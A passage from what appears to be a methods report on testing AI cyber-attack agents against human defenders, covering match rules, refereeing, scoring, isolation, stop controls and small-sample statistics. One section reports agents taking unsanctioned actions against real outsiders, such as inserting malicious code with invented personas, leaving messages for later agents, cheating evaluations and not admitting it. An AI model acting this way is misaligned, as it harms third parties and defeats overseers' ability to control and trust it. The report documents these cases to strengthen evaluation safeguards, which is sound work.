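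NullSec came first for preserving the most profit for its virtual business, and APT DOM and Citrusaurus were also in the top three. The beCloud team won a separate "AI detectives" prize for identifying the source of attacks most accurately. MaxPatrol O2, the company's own automated system, investigated incidents alongside the human teams, but Antipov notes that the organisers did not publish its place or comparable scores.

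His report also gives no accuracy figure for beCloud or any other team, and no count of human and AI attacks. Without these figures, the prize is weak evidence that defenders can recognise an AI attacker. If ten teams each judged ten attacks by tossing a coin, there would be a 43% chance that at least one team got eight or more right. The teams also knew that some of the attackers were AI agents, so they were looking for signs that an ordinary analyst might ignore.

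It is also unclear how autonomous the agents were. In the version of Standoff Defend that the company was testing in August, an expert could step in when an agent got stuck. If the October agents had similar help, some of the "AI" attacks included human decisions, and a team that attributed one of them to a human would have been partly right. In a September test that Antipov mentions, only 33 of 310 agents completed a full training attack, which suggests that agents of this kind often get stuck.

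### What the Tularosa study told its participants

Research on human attackers offers a better model for controlling what participants know. In *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019), 132 professional red teamers each spent two days attacking a simulated company network. The researchers varied the use of decoy machines separately from warnings about deception, to test whether decoys slow attackers down and whether a warning has an effect of its own.

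| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | No decoys, no warning | Decoys, no warning |
| B | No decoys, warning | No decoys, no warning |
| C | Decoys, no warning | No decoys, no warning |
| D | Decoys, warning | No decoys, no warning |

Groups A and C met the decoys in opposite orders, as in the example with two attackers. Members of Group B faced no deception but heard only that it *might* be present, which is a way to warn people without lying to them.

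The researchers tried to stop information from spreading. The same supervisors ran every session and read instructions and answers from a script. Participants worked in separate cubicles, couldn't discuss the task during breaks, and signed an agreement not to describe the network or its defences to anyone, including other participants. They attacked a new variation of the network on the second day. Evaluators would need a similar agreement for blue teams, because security professionals know one another and a team that plays in March could tell the April team what to expect.

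At the end of each day, participants described how strongly they believed deception was in use, and two raters scored their answers from 1 to 5. On the first day, people who had faced decoys averaged 3.60, against 2.19 for those who hadn't. People who had been warned about deception averaged 3.21, against 2.58 for those who hadn't, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. What people saw on the network apparently influenced them more than what the organisers said. Blue teams may likewise work out that they are facing an AI even if nobody tells them.

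An evaluator could adapt the design by replacing the decoys with an AI attacker and the warning with a statement that the attacker may be an AI. Comparing the four groups would separate the effect of the AI from the effect of expecting one. But Ferguson-Walter and colleagues had 132 people working alone, whereas an evaluator with 20 blue teams would have five in each group. With so few, the evaluator would probably do better to give every team the same warning and use the matches to compare attackers.

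## Rules of engagement, refereeing and scoring

The organisers, known as the white cell, set most conditions of a match, including what defenders know about their attacker. Their choices can change who wins even when both sides play the same way.

### What the white cell does

Before a match, the white cell writes the rules of engagement, sets the agent's objective and checks that the range works. It should also decide in writing how to handle difficult cases, because a referee who makes a rule during the match will usually know which side it favours.

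During the match, the white cell has to watch both sides. A referee who sees only the agent's log can't tell whether a fault or a defender caused a connection to fail, and one who sits with the blue team can't see an intrusion that the team has missed. At the collegiate competition, moderators in the team rooms pass on questions and report rule violations. NCCDC requires team captains to submit protests in writing, and the officials' rulings are final. At the Northeast regional, NECCDL gives final authority over scoring to a chief judge who has never had ties to any school in the league. An AI test would need a chief referee who works for neither the model's developer nor the defenders' employer.

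Referees also decide what happens when something breaks. At the Northeast regional, a team's first server restoration takes 30 points, and the charge then rises along the Fibonacci sequence, so seven restorations use up 990 of the team's 1,000 points for help. In a test of an attack agent, the points matter less than the foothold, which the agent loses when a server is restored from a clean copy. If the range itself failed, referees could stop the clock and restore the server from a copy made shortly before the fault, which would preserve the foothold. If the defenders broke the server, the clock should keep running, as it would at a real firm.

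Locked Shields handles such problems by adjusting scores. *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (2022), a case study by people who help run the exercise, says that part of the white team carries out special investigations. These investigators can award a bonus to a team that lost points through an infrastructure fault, or penalise one that tricked the scoring system.

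After the match, the white cell reconstructs events by lining up the logs from the agent, the network and the defenders. Their clocks must be synchronized, because a five-minute error can reverse the apparent order of a theft and its detection.

### Rules that decide matches

Six rules have an especially strong effect on the outcome.

| Rule | Setting that tends to help the agent | Setting that tends to help the blue team |
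|---|---|---|
| Allowed targets | Everything on the range, including monitoring servers and the defenders' AI tools | Business systems only |
| Disconnecting machines | Defenders need a manager's approval | Any analyst may act at once |
| Advance patching | Defenders first see the network when the match starts | Defenders have days to repair weaknesses |
| Starting access | A working employee account | Only the company's public addresses |
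| Time limit | Long enough for a slow, quiet attack | Too short for anything but a noisy one |
| Deceiving people | The agent may write to staff | The agent may not contact anyone |

A small change to the rule on who may disconnect a system can reverse a result. Suppose an agent will finish copying a customer database at 03:00, and an analyst recognises the intrusion at 02:40. If the rules let her isolate the database server without approval, she does so at 02:42 and the agent loses. If she has to ask a manager, played by a referee who takes 25 minutes to answer, the agent finishes first and wins. Organisers should base that delay on how long approval takes at the firms they want to learn about.

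The access an agent starts with can matter just as much. Suppose another agent needs three hours to get into a network and six more to find the data, and the defenders never notice it. In an eight-hour match that starts outside the network, the agent runs out of time with an hour's work left. If it starts with an employee's password that lets it straight in, it finishes two hours early.

Advance patching can make a match pointless. Locked Shields teams get a day to learn their network before the attacks begin. If a team used that day to close a range's only planted route, the agent would lose without anyone having to detect it. The white cell could prevent this by forbidding changes to some weak machines, such as an old payroll server that the fictional firm can't afford to replace.

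In Locked Shields, when the red team's attack depends on an employee opening a file, the people who play the employees are asked to open it, and the scenario treats the deception as successful. This is fair to the blue teams, but an agent that wrote clumsy emails would get in as easily as one that wrote convincing ones. A test of how well an agent deceives people would need role players who have agreed to receive such messages and who decide for themselves whether to believe them.

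Defenders should be free to deceive the agent with decoys and false messages, since a real firm could do the same, but the rules should bar private deals between the two sides. Qweary reports that after a ransomware attack at the 2026 Western Regional, one student team got its machines back from the red team in exchange for five squats per attacker. That did no harm in a student contest, but in a test of an AI agent it would make the recorded recovery time meaningless.

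### How Locked Shields and the collegiate competition keep score

Locked Shields rewards teams for keeping services available and deducts points for successful attacks. Pihelgas (2019), in *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises*, gives the formula that the exercise used in 2018. Each service has a weight W, the most points it can earn, and an uptime U between 0 and 1:

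points = W × W^(U − 1)

| Uptime | Points for a service with W = 1,000 | Points for a service with W = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 99% | 933 | 95 |
| 90% | 501 | 63 |
| 50% | 32 | 10 |

Play lasted 16 hours over the two days, so a team that took its most important service offline for 96 minutes to remove an intruder lost half of that service's points. In 2021, the organisers replaced this formula with an S-shaped curve. They reasoned that users tolerate a short outage but quickly lose patience with a longer one, and that they hardly care whether a service works 5% or 10% of the time.

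Availability made up about a third of the positive points in 2018, and a team could lose roughly as many to successful attacks. The organisers keep the two totals equal so that teams gain nothing by switching everything off. Technical categories usually make up 65–75% of the score. The rest comes from tasks such as situation reports, legal advice and media work, which people grade from 0 to 12.

Some teams have tried to earn availability points without running the services. Pihelgas describes teams using dummy programs to answer the automatic checks and turning online shops into static pages. A team that recognised the scoring server could also let it in and block everyone else, so the server changed its network addresses every 5 to 10 minutes. People playing ordinary users also test the systems.

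The collegiate scheme is simpler. At the 2026 Northeast regional, half of the available points came from services and half from injects, and successful attacks could remove up to half of the possible total.

### Why a weighted total is a poor measure of an attacker

A weighted total suits training because it rewards everything the organisers want people to practise. A team that stops every attack but writes no reports gets a lower score, which shows that it still has something to learn.

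A team's total score may not show how well the attacker did. Under the Northeast rules, a team that earns 90 of 100 possible points and loses the maximum of 50 to attacks finishes with 40. A team that earns 50 and loses 10 also finishes with 40, although the attackers did far less damage to it. *Trends and challenges* gives a real example from Locked Shields, in which three teams had very similar totals but one was much better at stopping attacks and worse at keeping services running.

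The limit on deductions also means that further break-ins don't affect a team's score once it has lost the maximum. Incident reports also distort the score, because a team that describes a theft well gets points back even though the attacker keeps the data.

Flags come closer to measuring an attack. ISEAGE's *Competition Scoring Guide*, from Iowa State University, deducts 100 points from a defending team each time attackers capture a flag from its server or plant one there, which proves that they could read or change important data. But flags make up only 20% of the overall score, and defending teams can earn back up to half of each loss.

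An evaluator could keep the flags and replace the total with a separate record of five results:

- **Objective reached:** whether the agent obtained a marked file or made a specified change.
- **Time taken:** the minutes from the agent's first access to the objective.
- **Detection:** when a defender first reported an intruder and correctly named an affected account or machine.
- **Containment:** when the agent lost its last access and did not regain it before the match ended.
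- **Services lost:** the minutes each service was down, with the agent's damage listed separately from the defenders' own shutdowns.

The last distinction matters because defenders cause much of the disruption. At Locked Shields, the red team usually leaves attacks on availability until the end, so overprotective blue teams cause most of the downtime.

### One theft under three rules

Even with good records, referees may disagree about who won. In the earlier insurance-company example, the agent logs in to the backup server at 01:30. Suppose an analyst reports an intruder there at 02:05. At 02:12 the agent finishes copying the customer database to a machine standing in for the attacker's server. The blue team removes the agent's access at 02:31, and the agent never regains it.

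The theft happened after the defenders detected the agent but before they removed it. Suppose four of an agent's 12 matches end this way, three end in an undetected theft, and five end in no theft. The agent wins seven matches, including this one, if any theft counts as a win, but only three if the theft must go undetected.

| Rule | Winner of this match | Agent's win rate over 12 matches |
|---|---|---|
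| The agent wins if it copies the data before the match ends | Agent | 58% |
| The agent wins only if it copies the data before detection | Blue team | 25% |
| A theft after detection counts as half a win | Neither | 42% |

For customer data, the rule that ignores detection makes the most sense, because disabling an account doesn't bring the data back. Requiring the theft to go undetected would suit a test of espionage, where stolen information may lose its value once the victim knows it was taken. The compromise of awarding half a win doesn't correspond to any loss a firm could suffer.

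Evaluators should choose the scoring rule before the first match and publish the record behind each verdict, so that readers who prefer another rule can apply it themselves. In this match, the defenders detected the agent after 35 minutes, the agent reached its objective after 42, and the defenders contained it after 61. The defenders win if the rule only requires them to detect the agent before it reaches its objective, but lose if they must contain it by then.

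### Measuring agreement between referees

Referees may disagree about when detection occurred. If the analyst's note at 02:05 had said only "odd backup login, will check", one referee might count it as detection while another might wait for a clearer report at 02:20. Under the rule that requires an undetected theft, the result of the match would depend on which time was used.

Two referees should therefore score every match independently, from the same anonymised logs. A third can settle disagreements, but the evaluator should publish the original scores too. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

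κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the referees agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each had given the same mix of answers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two referees practise on 40 recorded thefts and judge whether detection came before or after each one.

| | Referee B: before | Referee B: after |
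|---|---|---|
| Referee A: before | 22 | 5 |
| Referee A: after | 3 | 10 |

Referees A and B agree on 32 of 40 cases, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.80. Referee A answered "before" in 67.5% of cases and Referee B in 62.5%, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.675 × 0.625 + 0.325 × 0.375, or about 0.54. Kappa is then 0.56, which is too low if one disputed call can decide a match. The white cell should find out which wording caused the eight disagreements, rewrite the rule and have the referees judge new recordings.

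Kappa can be misleading when nearly all cases are alike. If the referees had both answered "before" 36 times and disagreed on the other four cases, twice in each direction, they would have agreed 90% of the time, yet kappa would be slightly below zero. Evaluators should publish the full table alongside kappa. For times, such as the moment of containment, the typical difference between referees in minutes is more useful than kappa.

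### Agents that leave the test

AI agents may not respect limits that human attackers usually understand even when nobody has written them all down. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which the institute tested seven models on two ranges, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations.

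Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of their sandbox. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the lack of network restrictions more surprising than the attacks. AISI also lists as factors misconfigured prompts that made some agents believe the task had no legitimate solution, the lack of monitoring designed for the evaluation, and the lack of any instruction against deceiving outsiders. The prompts can't be the whole explanation, because some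 agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

One agent also left public messages with accounts and files for other agents, and later agents found and used them. Runs that share information like this are not independent, so counting them separately would be unreliable even if nobody outside the test had been affected.

A week before it discovered the incident, AISI had published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of less dramatic rule-breaking. The study defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules. Every model tested tried it in AISI's cyber evaluations, for example by searching online for solutions or attacking the computer that hosted the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for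 Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures, because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

If an agent tried to cheat in 10% of matches, there would be a 72% chance of at least one attempt in a series of 12. The rate on a defended range could be quite different, and not every attempt would succeed. But a defended range offers extra ways to cheat. For example, an agent that read the referees' notes could learn which alerts the analysts had opened, and would then appear very good at avoiding detection.

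Asking the agent afterwards whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and some considered whether an action would break the rules and then took it anyway. Their written reasoning often showed no sign of cheating either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions.

AISI's definition of cheating also needs adapting for a match. It includes unintended solutions, but every solution is unintended on a range without a planted route, such as Zero Energy. Referees should instead define cheating by which systems, people and information are off limits, and accept any other route.

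### Isolation, stop controls and void runs

Written limits are necessary, but the network has to enforce them. The white cell can stock the range with the tools an agent may need and block every outside connection except the one to the model, which usually runs on its developer's servers. Before each match, it should test from the agent's machine that all other outside connections are blocked. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

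Isolation may still fail, so referees need live monitoring and a way to stop the agent. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines within about an hour of its first alert, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier.

A stop control should first cut the agent's network connection, then freeze the machines to preserve evidence and end the model's session. Any referee should be able to use it without asking permission, since a mistaken stop ruins only one match. The white cell should rehearse with an agent at work and measure the time from the order to the agent's last action. The defenders need an agreed code word, or they may take the sudden silence for part of the attack. After stopping its agents, AISI still had to work with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what the agents had left there.

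Full logs are the only way to establish afterwards what happened. They should include the agent's instructions, outputs and commands, all network traffic, and the defenders' actions and messages, and they should be stored where neither side can reach them. Referees should search the matches the agent lost for cheating as carefully as the ones it won. Otherwise they would remove dishonest wins but keep losses in which the agent wasted hours on a failed attempt to cheat.

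The rules also need to define when a match is void, because organisers may be lenient during the event, as they were when the AI blue team at the Western Regional probed the red team's servers. Suppose an agent wins 9 of 20 matches, two of them by reading the referees' notes. Its win rate is 45% if those wins count, 39% if the two matches are void and 35% if they count as losses.

A fair rule would void a match when the organisers caused the problem, for example by writing a prompt that made the task impossible, and count it as a loss for the agent when the agent broke a clearly stated limit. Whoever decides should know the cause of the problem but not who was winning. Replacing a void match usually requires a blue team that hasn't yet faced the agent.

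## Statistical designs for a small number of matches

An evaluator may have only a dozen match results to analyse. That leaves a wide range of plausible win rates, and the range is even wider if some blue teams played more than once.

### What 12 results can show

AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would also win 12 in a row 28% of the time, so the streak doesn't show that the model always succeeds. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. For an unbroken streak, the lower end is the rate L at which the streak would have only a 2.5% chance:

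L¹² = 0.025, so L ≈ 0.74

If the runs were independent, the true rate on that network could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 100%. For GPT-6 Astra, with 11 wins in 11 completed runs, the range is 72% to 100%. The win records don't distinguish the two models, although their solve times differ greatly. Records near 50% give even less precise estimates, since 6 wins in 12 matches are compatible with any true rate from 21% to 79%.

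Comparing two agents takes more matches. Suppose one agent truly wins 80% of its matches and another 40%. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power), using a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the agents are equal. A normal approximation gives the number of matches per agent:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

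Here p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is 22.3, so each agent needs 23 matches. With 12 matches each, the chance of detecting even this large difference is only about 50%. If the true rates were 60% and 40%, each agent would need 97 matches.

Some evaluators compare agents by checking whether their intervals overlap. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference only when they don't. This rule is cautious, because two records can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. The intervals for 9 wins in 12 (43–95%) and 3 wins in 12 (5–57%) overlap, but Fisher's exact test, which compares the two records directly, gives p = 0.039. Equally strong agents would produce a gap at least that large only about 4% of the time.

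*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) treats two models as equivalent when the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is risky with few matches, because one interval can lie inside the other just because both are wide. The interval for 6 wins in 12 lies inside the one for 3 wins in 6 (12–88%), but one agent's true win rate could still be twice the other's. Evaluators should decide beforehand the largest difference that would not matter, such as 10 percentage points, and claim equivalence only if the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin in either direction.

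### Why matches against the same team are not independent

The figure of 23 matches applies only if every match is against a new team. If an agent plays four matches against each of three teams, its results against the same team will tend to be similar, because the team keeps the same analysts, tools and habits. A fourth win over a weak team adds little evidence about how the agent would do against other teams.

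The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between teams. It is 0 if every team is equally hard to beat and 1 if each team always wins or always loses. It would be about 0.5 if the agent beat half the teams 85% of the time and the other half 15% of the time. With m matches per team, the evaluator divides the number of matches by the design effect to find how many independent matches they are worth:

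design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 12 matches over three teams, m is 4. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the 12 matches carry as much information as 12 ÷ 2.5 = 4.8 independent ones.

| Teams sharing 12 matches | Matches per team | Equivalent independent matches (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 12 | 1.8 |

More matches against the same three teams would never be worth more than six independent ones, however many the evaluator ran. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain why, using agents that attempt each of several tasks repeatedly. With teams in place of tasks, their formula for the variance of the average win rate over k teams is:

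variance = (τ² + v ÷ m) ÷ k

Here τ² is the variance between the teams' true rates, and v is the average variance of a single match against a given team. Extra matches per team reduce only the second term, while extra teams reduce both. The formula restates the design effect, because ρ equals τ² ÷ (τ² + v).

An evaluator will rarely know ρ in advance, and three teams are too few to estimate it, so the plan should show results for several values. At ρ = 0.2, the same 12 matches would give as much information as 7.5 independent matches.

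The correction applies only when the evaluator wants to generalise to other teams. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not in the population, according to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises that work. Likewise, a bank that only wants to know how an agent fares against its own security team gains information from every extra match against that team, apart from the effects of learning.

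The 23 matches between AI teams described earlier show how easily results in an analysis can depend on each other. Balassone and colleagues treated the 46 attacks and 46 defences as independent and called this conservative, which is true only if the paired results tend to rise and fall together. Under their strictest definition, a defence succeeded only if no opponent got in, so one team's success was the other's failure. Ignoring that link understates the uncertainty. They also didn't randomise or counterbalance the order of the agents.

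Repeated runs can be correlated even without a shared team. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that results from repeated evaluations often vary more than independent trials would, especially for agents. The 74% lower bound for Zero Energy may therefore be somewhat too high. It also applies to only one network, and more runs on that network would not show how the model performs on others.

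### Parallel groups, paired matches and Latin squares

Parallel groups are the weakest of the usual designs. The evaluator randomly assigns each blue team one agent to face. No team can learn from an earlier match, but distinguishing a win rate of 80% from one of 40% takes 46 teams, and chance may give one agent most of the weak teams.

A paired design, in which every team faces both agents, is stronger. The evaluator compares the two results within each team, so the team's strength cancels out. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends paired comparisons for the same reason. Correlation between a team's results makes this comparison more precise, although it makes estimates of the average win rate less precise. Detecting a difference between win rates of 80% and 40% takes about 25 teams if each team's two results are uncorrelated, and about 20 if their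 correlation is 0.3. The evaluator has to randomise the order of the agents and accept some risk that the first match affects the second.

The simplest analysis of paired matches is a sign test, which counts how many teams did worse against agent A and how many did worse against agent B. If the agents were equal, each team would be equally likely to do worse against either one. If all n teams do worse against the same agent, the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5ⁿ. This is 0.0625 for five teams and 0.031 for six, so a p-value below 0.05 requires at least six teams if all agree, or nine if one disagrees.

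The count excludes teams with the same result against both agents. At win rates of 80% and 40%, a team's two results would differ only 56% of the time if they were independent, so an evaluator would need about 11 teams to expect six with differing results.

Latin squares also balance the networks and the order of play. In a Latin square, each item appears once in every row and every column. The Graeco-Latin square below arranges agents A, B and C and networks X, Y and Z so that each agent also meets each network once.

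| Team | First match | Second match | Third match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A on X | B on Y | C on Z |
| 2 | B on Z | C on X | A on Y |
| 3 | C on Y | A on Z | B on X |

No agent gets an easier network or more tired opponents than the others, and no team sees the same network twice. But one square gives only nine results, just enough to estimate an overall average and the differences between agents, teams, networks and positions, so it can't also measure chance variation. B also always plays straight after A unless it plays first, so anything that teams learn from A affects mainly B. Adding three teams that play the same schedules in reverse fixes both problems and brings the total to 18 matches.

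### A model with terms for attacker, team, network and order

An evaluator can analyse all these designs with a mixed logistic model. If p is the chance that the agent wins a particular match, the model is:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = baseline + attacker + team + network + order

The left side is the log-odds of a win, which is 0 when p is 50%. It can take any value, so adding the terms on the right never produces a probability above 100%. The attacker, network and order terms have a separate fixed value for each agent, network and position. The model is called mixed because it combines these with team terms, which it treats as random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

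Suppose agent B's attacker term is 1 higher than agent A's in log-odds. Against a team that A beats half the time, B wins 73% of matches. Against a stronger team that A beats 20% of the time, B wins 40%. The same log-odds advantage adds 23 percentage points against the first team and 20 against the second.

The model assumes that B has this advantage against every team, so it would miss the reversals in the earlier example of the fast and quiet agents. An evaluator could add a term for each combination of agent and team, but could not tell a real reversal from luck with only one match per combination.

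The team terms allow partial pooling, in which the estimate for each team also uses results against the other teams. The more the teams differ, the more weight each team's own results get. Suppose an agent wins half its matches overall and wins both of its matches against one team. Using only those two matches gives an estimated win rate of 100% against that team, and ignoring differences between teams gives 50%. In a simple version of partial pooling, the estimate is 67% if ρ is 0.2 and 83% if ρ is 0.5.

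AISI's HiBayES is an open-source package for fitting such models. It uses Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with a stated assumption, called a prior, about which values were plausible before the data were collected. Luettgau and colleagues designed it partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. They built it for tests in which AI models answer questions and do tasks, but data from matches against blue teams have the same structure.

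With few teams, the prior can largely determine the result. In one HiBayES example, the prior for the spread between subject areas is a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1. It did little harm there because each area had more than a thousand answers. An evaluator who used the same prior for blue teams would be assuming, with 95% probability, that the spread between teams (σ) is below 0.2. If the average win rate is 50%, nearly all teams' win rates would then lie between 40% and 60%, and a handful of matches could not overturn that assumption. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) uses a much looser prior with a mean of 1. If σ equals 1 and the average is still 50%, 95% of teams would have win rates between about 12% and 88%.

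Before the first match, evaluators should simulate results from the prior alone, as Luettgau and colleagues recommend, and check that the simulated teams look realistic. After the matches, they should publish their conclusions under at least two reasonable priors. If changing the prior changes which agent ranks higher, the matches haven't established which is better.

Some evidence suggests that hierarchical models help when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares them with simpler methods, including the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results. On a benchmark for agents, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. But Pilditch found in simulations that intervals from a similar model, meant to contain the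 true value 94% of the time, did so only about 80% of the time. The software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations, so for very small tests it is reasonable to publish the individual results and claim little else.

A permutation test is safer when there are few teams and the evaluator has no good basis for a prior, because it relies only on the random assignment of agents to teams. If the agents were identical, swapping their labels wouldn't change any result, so the evaluator recalculates the difference between the agents' results under every assignment that the draw could have produced. The p-value is the share of those assignments with a difference at least as large as the observed one.

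In a permutation test, the evaluator must reassign whole teams rather than single matches, or the test will treat related results as independent. The number of teams also limits how small the p-value can be. With three teams per agent, there are 20 possible assignments, so the two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 0.10. With four per agent, there are 70, and the minimum is 0.029. The test does not produce estimates for individual teams, so evaluators may want to use it for the main comparison and a mixed model for those estimates.

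### Getting more information from each match

Recording only a win or a loss gives the least information about a match that may have lasted eight hours. Pilditch compared how many trials different kinds of score needed for a precise enough estimate. Pass-or-fail scores needed 16–41% of the planned trials, while continuous scores needed only 3–7%. The comparison used ordinary language-model benchmarks, and the two kinds of score came from different tasks, but the same principle applies to matches.

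The most useful addition is the time an agent takes to reach its objective. Some of these times will be incomplete. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault halted GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Statisticians call such a run censored, meaning that the agent hadn't succeeded when the run stopped and nobody knows what would have happened next.

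The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method, uses the hours an interrupted match ran before it stopped. In six invented matches of up to eight hours, the agent reaches its objective after 2, 3 and 5 hours, a fault stops one match after 4 hours, and the agent fails in the other two. Each time the agent succeeds, the method takes the matches that were still running and calculates the share that continue. Multiplying these shares (5/6 × 4/5 × 2/3) gives a 44% chance that the agent does not reach its objective within eight hours, so its estimated success rate is 56%. Leaving out the interrupted match would give 60%, and counting it as a failure would give 50%.

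When the defenders remove the agent from the network, evaluators should count the match as a failure and keep it in the calculation until the time limit. Censoring the match at the time of removal would assume that the removed agent was still as likely to succeed as one inside the network.

The number of stages an agent completes can separate agents that rarely win. NIST tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a 32-step range, which it finished in 1 of 10 attempts. The confidence interval for that success rate is 0.3% to 45%. Average progress is more informative. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. But steps are not equally difficult, and a network without a planted route has no fixed list of them. Evaluators could instead use general milestones, such as control of a second machine, an administrator's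 account and access to the target server.

Detection times are also useful, but a defender that detects attacks faster can still have a worse outcome. On the company range in the study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the alias2-mini defender detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, yet lost more machines. An evaluator should therefore name one main measure before the first match. Someone who compares two agents on ten measures and reports only the most striking result will often report a difference that is due to chance.

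### When to stop

An evaluator who wants to check the results every few matches and stop when one agent is clearly ahead has to set the stopping rule before the first result, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. If the agents are equal and the evaluator runs a 5% test at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%.

Testers can stop when the estimate is precise enough, regardless of who is winning. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, an open-source tool that does this for automated tests. It stops a test when the credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, is narrow enough or has stopped changing. It also collects extra data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, since a single rare success may matter a lot. In AISI's trials, optstop cut the number of planned runs by 57–97% with little effect on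 the scores.

Those trials had 200 items with 10 repeats each, and Pilditch warns that smaller designs leave less room for savings. The trials also used a 97% interval 5 percentage points wide. For an agent that wins half its matches, an interval that narrow would take about 1,900 independent matches. An interval 50 points wide would take about 19, a more realistic target with human opponents but not a very informative one.

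The rule of stopping once the interval no longer changes is unsuitable for most matches. AISI describes a stable interval as a sign that more data would add nothing. With only three blue teams, the interval may stop shrinking while still very wide, because further matches against the same teams add little information. The evaluator then needs new teams.

The tool also requires that the order of the results not matter. Pilditch notes that drift during an evaluation may invalidate the decision to stop, and a blue team that improves with each match causes such drift. Evaluators can reduce the problem by using fresh teams in random order, or by analysing first and second matches as separate groups.

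They could first run optstop in its shadow mode, which reports when it would have stopped the test but lets the test continue. If they do stop early, they should finish the current block of teams so that each agent has played equally often in each position and on each network.

### When Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings mislead

Organisers with many agents and teams may want to rank them all on one scale. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a strength s, and the chance that agent i beats team j is:

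P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Elo ratings, used in chess, follow the same curve on a different scale and update after each game. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Elo works well when many competitors have played one another, their strength is fairly stable, and a single number describes it adequately. A small series of defended matches may meet none of these conditions.

The fast and quiet agents from the earlier example show the problem with rating an agent by a single number. Both win 45% of their matches on average across the quick responders and the thorough searchers, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of matches gives them the same strength. The model then predicts that each agent beats the quick responders 40% of the time, but the true rates are 20% and 60%.

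An undefeated agent, such as one with 12 wins in 12 matches, has no finite Bradley–Terry rating unless the analyst adds a prior, and the rating then depends heavily on that prior. If two agents have no opponents in common because one has faced only novice teams and the other only experts, the results can't place them on the same scale. Elo ratings also depend on the order of the matches, so a team that learned during the series may end with a different rating from one that had the same results in reverse order.

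Ratings can also look more exact than they are. Nine wins in 12 matches against equally rated teams suggest a lead of about 190 Elo points, but the 95% interval runs from 50 points behind to about 490 ahead. Evaluators who publish ratings should include these intervals and the table of who beat whom.

### Three meanings of reproducibility

A "reproducible" result may be one where someone else can repeat the analysis, repeat the procedure, or obtain the same result with new teams. A test can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, an analyst might get the same p-value from the original records even if the agent would lose every match against new teams.

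| What someone repeats | What the evaluator must publish |
|---|---|
| The analysis, with the original records | Every match, including void ones, with its team code, network, order, times and outcome; each referee's scores; the analysis code and priors; the plan written before the first match |
| The procedure, with the same kind of test | The agent's model version, instructions, tools, token budget and safeguards; a copy of the range and its monitoring settings; the rules of engagement; the defenders' briefing and training; the referees' guide |
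| The result, with new teams | The population of teams; how the evaluator invited them and how many refused; their skill scores and AI tools; the range of new results that would count as agreement |

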